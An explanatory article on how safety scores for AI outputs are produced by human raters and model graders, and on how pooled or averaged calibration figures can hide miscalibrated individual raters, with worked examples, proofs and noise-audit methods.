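# How pooled calibration can hide miscalibrated individuals among AI safety raters and graders

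## How AI outputs are scored for safety, and what calibration means

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need to know how often their models produce harmful answers and how harmful those answers are. No instrument measures harm directly, so a rater reads the answer and scores it. The rater may be an employee, a contractor, a psychiatrist or a worker on a crowdsourcing site. It may also be another language model following written instructions, called a model grader, an LLM judge or an autograder.

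Raters differ, and whoever runs a team usually checks its scores against an outcome, an expert label or an agreed standard, any of which may contain error. Even when the team's scores match this reference on average, individual raters may still be miscalibrated. The word "calibrated" also has at least three meanings in this field, which are easy to confuse.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest score is a harm rating. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight model releases, annotators rated each response on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". A 2 meant minor, negligible impact, and a 4 meant significant harm with long-lasting consequences. In the first phase, seventeen annotators produced 47,408 ratings of 2,904 responses, or about sixteen per response. Other projects collect far fewer ratings per item. *From Hard Refusals to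 Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which three to five people judged each comparison.

Some harm scales combine two judgments: how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. In the OpenAI work, a model grader used such a scale to sort unsafe responses into four levels, and *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) asked clinicians to make the same combined judgment about health advice. Two raters can agree on both severity and likelihood but weigh them differently.

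In a preference choice, the rater picks between two answers instead of scoring them on a scale. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired people to attack a chatbot, showed them two candidate replies at each turn and asked which was more harmful, deliberately leaving "harmful" undefined. The method is attractive because a harsh rater and a lenient one can make the same choice, but that choice doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable.

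The same attackers, known as red-teamers, also rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. Ganguli and colleagues then had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the four raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to yes or no.

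Model graders usually score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In the OpenAI evaluation, a grader labelled each response safe or unsafe under the company's content policy and scored its helpfulness from 1 to 4. Model graders now do much of the scoring because they can score thousands of responses without stopping.

### What the scores decide

Yuan and colleagues use scores directly in training. They give each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and reward the model with their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. The grader's safety score can therefore change which response training favours. Suppose a detailed answer on a sensitive subject has *h* = 0.9, and a polite refusal that suggests alternatives has *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, so the refusal's reward is 0.50. If the grader gives the detailed answer *s* = 0.8, its reward is 0.72 and training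 favours it. If a harsher grader gives it *s* = 0.5, its reward falls to 0.45 and training favours the refusal.

Scores are also published as results. The most common summary in red-teaming research is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge, human or automatic, from the criterion it is meant to apply. Readers want to know how often a system violates the criterion, but the judge is often a very imperfect stand-in for it.

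In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of automatic evaluator matters by running eight of them on identical responses from two older open models. On the same 520 responses from Llama-3, a classifier called HarmBench counted 10 (1.9%) as successful attacks, OpenAI's Moderation filter counted 40 (7.7%), and one of the researchers, labelling by hand, counted 26 (5.0%). Only six of the filter's 40 were among the researcher's 26. Most of the others were refusals to help with bombs or weapons, which the filter had flagged for mentioning them. The hand labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues do not treat them as the truth, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is hard to defend under any definition of harm.

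The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One grader scored responses from 1 to 5. The same scores gave a success rate of 4.6% when a 3 or above counted as success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

A release threshold is a cutoff on a figure of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs evaluations that can inform organisations' decisions, but it does not define the thresholds. If a developer had a rule against releasing any model with an attack success rate above 4%, Llama-3 would pass on the HarmBench count and fail on the other two.

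### One answer, three raters, one number

This example is invented, but its scale and cutoff are the ones OpenAI's human reviewers used. A score of 0 means unsafe, 1 borderline unsafe, 2 borderline safe and 3 safe, and 2 or above counts as safe. A user asks how thieves get into locked cars. The model describes the common methods in general terms and names one device. Two people and a model grader score the answer.

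| Rater | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3 | All of this is common knowledge |
| Ben | 1 | Naming the device helps a thief |
| Model grader | 2 | General overview with one specific detail |

The team takes the mean, as the annotation guidelines in *ESC-Skills* (2026) prescribe for three annotators. The mean is 2.0, so the answer counts as safe. It is one of 1,000 answers, 900 of which count as safe, and the developer publishes "90% safe".

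Averaging hid the disagreement, because scores of 2, 2 and 2 would have given the same result as 3, 1 and 2. It also removed Ben's reason for the low score, which matters if Ben was right about the device and the other two missed it. But Ben may be hard on every answer, and we can't tell which from this one row. We would need Ben's scores on many answers that the others also scored. The cutoff then removed how close the average was to being unsafe. This answer was exactly at the cutoff, and one point less from any of the three would have made it count as unsafe, yet the published figure counts it the same as an answer that everybody gave a 3.

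Even the order of the steps can change the result. If three raters give an answer scores of 2, 2 and 0, averaging first gives 1.33, which is below the cutoff, so the answer is labeled unsafe. Applying the cutoff to each score first and then taking a majority vote labels it safe, two to one.

Real pipelines can have more layers than this. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) combined annotators' labels and testers' own impressions into a single risk score out of 10. A meal-planning application scored 6.30. Its three component scores were 6.30 from scripted test prompts, 3.39 from red-teaming and 2.80 from ordinary users' sessions. The red-teaming score was the average of 3.74 from annotators and 3.05 from the red-teamers. In all three examples NIST printed, the final score equals the highest component score. If that is the rule, the red-teamers could have changed their ratings of the meal planner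 considerably without changing its final score.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

In forecasting, calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. If a rater gives a 70% chance of harm to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should turn out harmful. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the items into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of items in it:

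ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

Suppose a rater gives 100 answers a 70% chance of being harmful, and 60 of them are. The rater gives another 100 answers a 20% chance, and 20 of them are harmful. The gaps between the predicted and actual rates are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.05.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applies this measure to a model grader that judged search results. A naive conversion of the grader's raw preference scores into probabilities of passing a criterion had an error of 0.371, and a fitted statistical model reduced it to 0.017. Both errors were calculated against the grader's own pass-or-fail answers, so they measure consistency with the grader, not with people. The error against 7,080 human grades was 0.054, which is still small. Any calibration figure needs to be reported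 with the reference it was calibrated to.

Calibration can also mean that scores which aren't probabilities match a reference scale. In this sense, a rater is calibrated if they give a 2 to the outputs an expert panel would give a 2, and a grader is calibrated if its scores don't run higher or lower than people's.

The third meaning is a training session. ETS, which runs the GRE admissions exam, requires essay raters on most of its programmes to take a calibration test each day before scoring. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied 46 experienced raters and concluded that the daily test may be unnecessary, because the first day's session still influenced raters through at least three days of scoring. AI evaluators have adopted the practice. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*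 (2026) spent 90 minutes on scales, anchor points and practice ratings before scoring 360 chatbot responses. *SafeTutors* (2026) required its annotators to agree with reference labels on at least 80% of a pilot set.

Passing a session is weak evidence of calibration in either of the other senses. On a pilot set of 30 items, 80% agreement means 24 matches, and the six misses could all be unsafe answers that the annotator called safe. The procedure in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) is better on this point because the organisers discuss any gap of two points or more and also look for raters who consistently score too low. But it uses only ten responses, a small sample for distinguishing a consistent tendency from chance.

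### Checking an ordinal score

Most safety scores are ordinal, meaning the categories have an order but the distance from 1 to 2 may not equal the distance from 3 to 4. A 2 on a safety scale is not a probability, so the forecasting check needs an extra step. The analyst picks an event, such as an expert panel finding a policy violation, and counts how often it occurs among the answers in each category. If the panel finds violations in 20% of the answers that Ana scored 2 and in 5% of those that Ben scored 2, their 2s correspond to different risks. Neither rater is miscalibrated yet in the strict sense, because nobody specified what risk a 2 should represent. Once the team's guidelines or a fitted model assign a probability to each category, the analyst can apply the forecasting check as usual.

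Checking against a reference scale is more direct. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compares a model grader's harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, with the mean of four human annotators. The grader missed the human mean by 0.38 points on average. A single human missed the mean of the other three by 0.36, and on that basis the paper calls the grader close to human level. It also reports a bias of −0.29, which on the usual reading (grader minus human) means the grader scored harm too low on average. Together, the 0.38 and 0.29 imply that nearly nine-tenths of the grader's total error was in that direction. The humans' errors must cancel out across the four annotators, because each was measured against the other three, so the similar error sizes don't show the grader's bias.

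Such averages treat the steps of the scale as equal in size. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) avoids this assumption by matching ranks. For example, it maps the score at the 80th percentile of a grader's scores to the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Accuracy measures how well a rater's scores match the reference, item by item. If the reference marks four of ten answers as harmful, a rater who labels nine of the ten correctly is 90% accurate. Agreement measures how well raters match each other. Two raters who both call all ten answers harmless agree perfectly, but each is 60% accurate. Calibration measures whether, among items given the same probability of harm, the share that are harmful matches that probability. A rater who gives every answer a 40% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated on this set, but the scores don't help identify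 which four are harmful.

Teams tend to report agreement because it needs no reference. Educational testers have long warned against relying on it. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, notes that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate, and that the standard coefficients describe the group without diagnosing individual raters. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) adds that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy. The same problem occurs with model graders. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer survey questions about hateful comments. The models agreed well on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement coefficient, was 0.758), but its five response options did not work as an ordered scale.

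### How raters differ

Severity is a rater's tendency to judge more harshly than others on the same items, and leniency is its opposite. A severe rater gives high scores on a harm scale and low scores on a safety scale. Some of the literature uses "severe" in the opposite sense. In the many-facet Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol fit, a statistical model that separates the effects of raters from those of items, a "severe" rater is less inclined to call a comment hateful.

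Centrality is a tendency to use the middle of the scale and avoid its ends. The opposite tendency is extremity. If the reference scores for three answers are 1, 3 and 5 and a rater gives 2, 3 and 4, the averages are identical, but the rater has scored the very bad answer too high and the very good one too low. In *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2021) estimated severity and centrality for essay raters and found them only moderately correlated in one study and uncorrelated in another, so a test for severity can easily miss centrality.

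Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer affects all the sub-scores. For example, the rater gives a courteous, well-organised answer high marks for accuracy and safety as well as for tone. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) guard against this by giving the model grader one criterion at a time. Raters can also differ in ways that these three terms do not cover, so noise audits use the separate terms level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

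Suppose Ana, Ben and the model grader score a thousand answers, and the team's average score is within a tenth of a point of an expert panel's. What can the person running the team conclude from this about Ana, Ben or the grader individually?

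## Checking a pooled calibration figure rater by rater

The person running the team can conclude very little about any one of the three raters from the pooled figure, because one rater's errors can offset another's. How they offset depends on how the analyst pooled the scores. Stacked calibration puts every score into one table and checks the table as if a single rater had produced all of it. Calibration of the average takes the mean of the raters' scores for each item, then checks those means. An analyst could report either result as "the team's calibration error", but the two can differ greatly on the same ratings.

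### How errors cancel in a stacked table

Suppose the raters give probabilities of harm. Take every rating with the score *s*. Let *w_r* be rater *r*'s share of those ratings, and let *f_r* be the harmful fraction of the items that rater *r* scored *s*. The rater's error at that score is *s* − *f_r*, which is positive when the rater overstates the risk. The harm rate in the stacked table, *f*, is the average of the individual rates weighted by the shares. Since the shares add up to 1, the stacked error is the same weighted average of the individual errors:

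s − f = Σ_r w_r × (s − f_r)

The errors keep their signs in this average, so opposite errors can cancel. If two raters use a score equally often, and one is 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low, the stacked error at that score is zero. The identity also holds for bins that cover a range of scores, with the average prediction in the bin in place of *s*, and for severity scales, with the mean reference score in place of the harm rate.

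Expected calibration error, or ECE, does ignore signs, but only after stacking has already mixed the raters together. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so at each score

|s − f| ≤ Σ_r w_r × |s − f_r|

Averaging both sides over all the scores, weighted by the number of ratings at each, gives

ECE of the stacked table ≤ Σ_r (N_r / N) × ECE of rater r

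where *N_r* is the number of ratings from rater *r* and *N* is the total. The two sides are equal only if, at every score, nobody errs in the opposite direction from anyone else. A stacked error of 8 points therefore does show that the individual errors average at least 8 points. A stacked error of zero doesn't show that they are small.

In an invented example, raters A and B each score the same 200 items, 100 of which are harmful, and use only two scores.

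| | Given 70% | Harmful among them | Given 30% | Harmful among them | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 150 | 100 (67%) | 50 | 0 (0%) | 10 points |
| B | 50 | 40 (80%) | 150 | 60 (40%) | 10 points |
| Stacked | 200 | 140 (70%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0 points |

A's gaps are 3.3 points at the higher score and 30 at the lower, for a weighted average of 0.75 × 3.3 + 0.25 × 30 = 10 points. B is off by 10 points at both scores. A overstates the risk at both scores and B understates it at both, so the two raters simply differ in severity, which the stacked table doesn't show.

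The difference matters once the team acts on the scores. Suppose it escalates any item with a score of 50% or more to a senior reviewer. A escalates 150 items, including all 100 harmful ones. B escalates 50 items, catching only 40 of the harmful ones and missing the other 60. If the team sends each item to A or B at random, it catches 70% of the harmful items on average, and whether it catches a given one can depend on which rater scores it.

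Raters' errors are unlikely to cancel this exactly by chance, but ordinary management tends to bring them closer to cancelling. If a team leader keeps adjusting the guidelines until the pooled figure matches the reference, the adjustments remove the error that the raters share and can leave their opposite errors in place.

### Averaging is a different operation

A's and B's 400 ratings have a stacked calibration error of zero, but averaging their scores item by item produces an error. Its size depends on how A rated the 10 harmless items to which B gave 70%. If A also gave them all 70%, the averages fall into three groups: 50 items at 70%, of which 80% are harmful; 100 items at 50%, of which 60% are harmful; and 50 items at 30%, none of which are harmful. The calibration error of the averages is then 15 points. If A gave all 10 items 30%, the error is 12 points.

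If every rater is calibrated, the pooled figure is accurate when their ratings are stacked, because the identity then averages zeros. It can still mislead when their ratings are averaged. For example, two other raters, each perfectly calibrated, might score 1,000 items, half of them harmful. Each rater looks at a different warning sign and gives every item either an 80% or a 20% chance of being harmful, and their mistakes are independent given whether the item is harmful.

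| Scores | Average | Items | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 80% | 80% | 340 | 320 (94%) |
| One 80%, one 20% | 50% | 320 | 160 (50%) |
| Both 20% | 20% | 340 | 20 (6%) |

When both raters see a warning sign, the item is more likely to be harmful than either could know alone, but their average stays at 80%. The average has a calibration error of 9.6 points, although neither rater has any on their own.

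Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that taking a weighted average of well-calibrated experts' distributions can only reduce calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that for yes-or-no events such as "this answer is harmful", any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if it gives positive weight to at least two forecasts that sometimes differ.

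In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää uses an example of two doctors. One sees only a patient's MRI scan, the other sees only a blood test, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than 90%, but every kind of mean leaves the estimate at 90%. Averaging under-represents what only one forecaster knows, so the average is underconfident (too close to the middle).

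For probabilities, a short piece of algebra gets to the same place. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, let *p_i* be rater *i*'s score, and let *m* = Σ w_i p_i be the weighted average. If rater *i* is calibrated, then the mean of *y* × *p_i* over all items equals the mean of *p_i*², because *y* averages *p_i* among the items with that score. It follows that the mean of *y* × *m* equals the mean of Σ w_i p_i². If *m* were calibrated too, the mean of *y* × *m* would also have to equal the mean of *m*². But

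Σ w_i p_i² − m² = Σ w_i (p_i − m)²

The right-hand side is the spread of the raters around their average. It is positive on every item where they disagree, so the average can be calibrated only if they never disagree.

This argument does not require *y* to be 0 or 1. Satopää extends the result to any numeric outcome, which would include a severity score. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) extend it to raters who give a whole distribution over possible outcomes and show that the averaged distribution is too wide.

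The result requires calibration in the strict sense, at each score and on the same population of items. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also uses a weaker "global" definition, under which an average of calibrated members is itself calibrated. This does not contradict the result, because global calibration only compares the mean prediction with the overall harm rate. If each rater's mean prediction matches that rate, so does the mean of their averaged predictions, but predictions can still differ greatly from the harm rate at particular scores.

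The theorem also implies that if the raters differ and their average is calibrated, at least one of them is miscalibrated. The same algebra gives a minimum size for the individual errors. When the average is exactly calibrated, the spread above must equal the weighted mean of (*p_i* − ½) × (*p_i* − *f_i*), where *f_i* is the harm rate at rater *i*'s score. Since *p_i* − ½ lies between −½ and ½, the individual calibration errors must average at least twice the spread. If scores typically lie 20 points from the item's average, the spread is 0.2² = 0.04, and the individual errors average at least 8 points. An analyst can compute this minimum from the scores alone.

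### What averaging does to real judgments

Most studies of probability judgment find that raters are overconfident. Hora found that an equally weighted average of overconfident experts' probabilities can be better calibrated than the individual experts are. In data from training exercises, most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts.

*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports data on both situations. Its calibration index is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so lower is better. In the first dataset, 60 Swedish students answered questions comparing randomly chosen countries, and individually they were reasonably well calibrated. As the researchers averaged more students together, from 1 to 60, the index steadily worsened from 0.009 to 0.056, and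 the averages became underconfident. But the averages were also more useful. A single student's estimate, when it wasn't exactly 50%, was on the correct side of 50% about 82% of the time, compared with nearly 95% for the average of all 60. The overall error score, which reflects both calibration and the ability to separate true statements from false ones, improved from 0.174 to 0.142.

In a new experiment, 64 people from a university community in North Carolina judged statements about the populations of American cities, and they were overconfident. Here the index improved as the group grew, from 0.03 or 0.04 for individuals (depending on the response format) to 0.00 for groups of 32, whose calibration curves lay very close to the diagonal. The average was well calibrated even though the individuals were overconfident, a risk that follows from the theorem. Their overconfidence happened to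 offset the push toward underconfidence that comes from averaging. Another group size or a different set of questions could upset that balance.

In the same experiment, everyone judged each statement twice. Averaging a person's two answers gave a calibration index of 0.047, no better than the 0.040 for single answers. Averaging one answer from each of two people lowered it to 0.034. Ariely and colleagues explain that averaging in a second answer from the same person mostly removes random error, while a second person may also know something different.

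Many teams collect yes-or-no labels instead of probabilities and treat the share of "harmful" votes, which is also an average, as the probability of harm. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested vote shares on 39 datasets labelled by people and found an average calibration error of 12.0 points, mostly from underconfidence. The Dawid-Skene model, an established alternative that estimates each annotator's error rates and uses them to interpret the votes, did no better. Its average error was 13.6 points, and it tended toward overconfidence.

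Singer and colleagues also proved that, in a very large crowd of independent annotators, the vote share becomes calibrated only if the crowd's average accuracy approaches 100%. If annotators are right 80% of the time, for example, each harmful item gets about 80% of the votes for "harmful" and each harmless item gets about 20%. Nearly every item with an 80% vote share is therefore harmful, whereas calibration would require 80% of them to be.

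Independent errors are a poor assumption for model graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that errors in repeated votes from the same model, Qwen3, had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that even nine judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent votes, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. When a panel's members give nearly the same probabilities, the calibration of their average describes each of them fairly well, because they have few differences to average out. But averaging does not remove an error that they all share, however many graders the team adds.

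### Splitting the figure

To split a pooled figure, the analyst needs the raw ratings from before any averaging, with a rater, an item, a score and a reference label in each row. Rows for model graders also need a version number. For every rater and every score, the analyst counts the ratings, computes the harm rate and subtracts it from the score. The analyst should use the same bins for all raters. At each score, the raters' gaps, weighted by their shares of the ratings, must add up to the stacked gap; otherwise the table contains a mistake.

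Keeping the signs of the gaps is useful because A and B both have an ECE of 10 points, and only the signs show that one overstates risk while the other understates it. Computing the share of harmful items each rater would catch at the team's actual cutoff is also useful, because that is where B's errors do the damage.

Raters also need comparable items. Ariely and colleagues discuss two groups of students who used the probability scale almost identically, with the same mean and spread. One group got randomly chosen questions and looked well calibrated. The other got questions that fellow participants had picked as good tests of knowledge, answered fewer of them correctly and looked overconfident. A safety rater who gets harder items can look miscalibrated for the same reason. The safest design gives all raters the same items or assigns items at random.

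Even after splitting by rater, some errors can still cancel. A rater may overstate the risk of answers about drugs and understate the risk of answers about self-harm, and these errors will offset each other among answers given the same score. The same identity applies with topics in place of raters. In another of their datasets, Ariely and colleagues found nearly perfect calibration indices for individuals whose estimates for particular items were widely scattered around the right value, because grouping the estimates by score had averaged out the scatter.

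### Why some raters look bad by chance

The main risk in splitting the data by rater is that each bin may hold too few items to distinguish miscalibration from chance. Suppose a rater has given 70% to 50 items. If the rater is perfectly calibrated, the standard error of the harm rate in that bin is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points. The observed harm rate would then differ from 70% by 10 points or more about one time in six. In a team of 20 such raters, about three would show a gap that large by chance.

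Low scores are also hard to check for a single rater. In a bin at 2%, a calibrated rater's 50 items should include one harmful item on average, but there is a 36% chance that they include none.

Chance also distorts the comparison between the stacked figure and the individual ones. Positive and negative chance errors cancel in a stacked table, but an individual ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance can only push it up from zero. With 50 ratings in the 70% bin, a perfectly calibrated rater shows a gap of about 5 points on average. Twenty such raters working on separate items have 1,000 ratings in the stacked bin, where the average gap is about 1 point. An analyst who compared the two gaps might wrongly conclude that pooling had hidden miscalibration.

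Simulation shows how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated rater could get by chance. For each rater, the analyst keeps the actual scores, randomly labels each item harmful or harmless using the rater's stated probabilities, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. The rater's real ECE should be clearly higher than is typical in the simulations before anyone treats it as evidence of miscalibration. To compare raters who scored the same items, the analyst should resample whole items, because a doubtful reference label affects everyone who scored that item.

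More ratings reduce the standard error only slowly. Cutting it from 6.5 points to about 3 in the 70% bin takes about 200 ratings. Splitting the data more finely can offset the gain from adding ratings. With 20 raters, five scores and four harm categories, there are 400 cells, so 10,000 ratings give an average of 25 per cell. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a related shortage in panels of model graders. Each added grader increases the number of output combinations that the human labels have to cover, and ten yes-or-no graders can produce 1,024.

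Partial pooling makes better use of the ratings there are. Instead of taking each rater's gap at face value or giving everyone the team's, it moves each rater's gap part of the way toward the team's:

estimate = team gap + B × (rater's gap − team gap), with B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the rater's gap and τ is the standard deviation of the real differences between raters. Suppose the observed gaps of 20 raters have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and chance alone would produce 6.5. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives τ = √(8.2² − 6.5²), or 5 points. If the team gap is zero, a rater with an observed gap of 14 points on 50 ratings gets an estimate of about 5. Another rater with the same gap on 400 ratings gets almost 12. An extreme rater with few ratings will therefore look ordinary for a while, so a small estimate from a small sample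 isn't good evidence that the rater is well calibrated.

Significance tests need their own correction. Twenty raters and five scores make 100 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about five will be significant even if nobody is miscalibrated. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This limits false alarms but can miss real gaps, since a gap in a bin of 50 would have to exceed 22 points. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one (in position *k*, say) that is no larger than *k* × 0.05 / 100, and flags everything up to that position. Under its usual assumptions, no more than 5% of the flagged gaps are false alarms on average. It is often better to run fewer tests, such as one per rater on the gap near the escalation cutoff, and to choose them before looking at the results.

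In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) audited a program that estimates, from the first steps of a coding agent's run, whether the run will succeed or fail. Cao applied it to ten agents and split its calibration by agent and by type of prediction. When Cao compared agents in pairs using the same trained predictor, the median difference in calibration gap was only 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure, which did not support broad differences between agents. But two combinations of agent and prediction type had median gaps of about 14 and 11 points, and these kept their sign when Cao resampled the tasks, split them in half and changed the stopping threshold. The pattern did not replicate on a second benchmark, where one of the two combinations produced no decisions to check. Agents are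 not raters, but a team that splits its pooled figure by rater might well find something similar, with most differences small, a few persistent, and no guarantee that even those will carry over to new material.

### Does anything matter except the team's output?

A reasonable objection to this work is that nobody outside the team sees Ana's or Ben's scores, only the result. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* likewise argues that only the final prediction of a combined machine-learning model needs to be well calibrated.

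If the same full panel scores every item and the team uses only the average, the objection is largely right. The calibration of the average is then the relevant figure, and a good stacked figure does not establish it, as A and B showed. Requiring each member to be calibrated could even backfire. The 60 Swedish students were well calibrated but their average was not, so a team that corrected every member would still have to recalibrate the average. The team should not necessarily drop its weakest members either. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that calibrating a full panel of model judges usually gave better probabilities than first removing the less accurate ones.

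A full panel doesn't correct every error, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who looked for blast cells (immature blood cells) in sets where few images contained them. In one condition, the average person missed more than half of the blast cells, and combining more judgments per image raised the crowd's miss rate. The arithmetic of majority voting explains the increase. If each person independently misses 58% of the targets, a majority of three misses 62% and a majority of nine misses 69%.

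The objection fails when only one rater scores each item. Teams often do this to save money, and it also happens in training runs where a single grader's score sets the reward. The calibration of the average then describes a panel that never scores any item, and a stacked figure describes a typical rating across the whole team. Each decision depends on the calibration curve of the person or model that scored the item.

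Some pipelines combine the two arrangements. One rater screens every item, and a panel judges the ones that rater escalates. If B is the screener, 60 of the 100 harmful items never reach the panel, so they are missing from any figure computed from the panel's scores.

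## Running a noise audit and choosing its statistics

In everyday work, raters rarely share enough items for a fair comparison, because most answers go to only one rater or a few. In a noise audit, the organiser creates this overlap by having several professionals judge the same cases independently, then measures how much their judgments differ. The best-known examples come from the book *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). Kahneman told The Conversation that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only in a set of them.

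### Audits of insurers and judges

In 2015 the researchers studied 48 underwriters, who set the prices of policies, at a large insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%. Quotes of $10,000 and $17,600 differ by about that much if the difference is taken as a share of their average. Claims adjusters valuing the same claim had a median difference of 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. One senior executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, from customers lost to high quotes and claims paid on low ones.

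In the older sentencing audit, *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) interviewed 264 US federal judges and analysed the answers of 208. Each judge read 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, with seven facts about the crime and the offender, and chose the sentence the offender should actually serve. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, reports that two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

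Clancy and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in prison terms. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of it, and differences between the judges' averages for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to particular features of a case. Their different reactions to the type of crime alone, robbery or fraud, accounted for 11.7% of the variation. A 1974 study of 20 cases had found a similar pattern. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a few judges were consistently harsh or lenient, but the more important finding was that some were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse.

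The split of variation between cases and judges depended heavily on what the judges were deciding. For the length of supervision after release, differences between cases explained 1% of the variation, and differences between the judges' averages explained 55%. A safety team that scores harm, helpfulness and tone should therefore expect a separate result for each.

Kahneman thinks noise is surely worse in real courtrooms than in these simplified cases. Clancy and colleagues are more cautious and treat their figures as indications of real disparity, not precise measures. They acknowledge that judges with more information might agree more, though they cite research suggesting that sentencing decisions rest on only about five factors. Simplified cases are less of a problem in an audit of AI outputs, because raters can score real conversations in full.

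### Splitting error into bias and noise

Let *x_ri* be rater *r*'s score for item *i*, *t_i* the reference score and *m_i* the mean of all the raters' scores for that item. A rater's error, *x_ri* − *t_i*, is the sum of the panel's error, *m_i* − *t_i*, and the rater's distance from the panel, *x_ri* − *m_i*. If we square this and average over the raters, the cross term disappears, because the distances from a mean add up to zero. Averaging over the items as well gives

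mean squared error = average of (m_i − t_i)² + average of (x_ri − m_i)²

or, in the book's shorter form, MSE = bias² + noise². It is safer to square the panel's error item by item, as here, than to square its overall average, in which opposite errors would cancel. The noise term contains no reference score, so a team can measure noise before it has any agreed right answers.

Noise splits again. Part of a rater's distance from the panel is the rater's average distance over all items, which gives level noise. The rest is specific to the item and gives pattern noise:

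noise² = level² + pattern²

If raters score each item only once, occasion noise is mixed in with pattern noise. Clancy and colleagues had no repeated cases, so some of their 34% may be judges disagreeing with themselves. When raters do score items twice, half the average squared difference between their first and second scores estimates the occasion variance. It is half because both scores vary. Subtracting it from the pattern variance leaves the stable part:

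noise² = level² + stable pattern² + occasion²

The next example is invented. Three raters score four answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average error | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | |
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | +1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Panel mean | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

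The panel mean is right on every item, so the bias term is zero and all the error is noise. The average of the three raters' squared errors is (2 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2.67, so a typical individual score is off by about 1.6 points.

The raters' averages are 6, 4 and 5, which are 1, 1 and 0 points from the overall average of 5, so the level variance is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. After we subtract each rater's average error, A and B are each off by 1 point on every item and C by 2 points, so the pattern variance is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2.00. Three-quarters of the noise would remain even if the team corrected every rater's average perfectly.

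C has no average bias but makes the largest errors. A manager who checks only whether raters run high or low would pick C as the example for the others to follow. Still, C's ratings help keep the panel's average accurate. Without C, the average of A and B would be 3, 3, 7 and 7, wrong by a point on every item.

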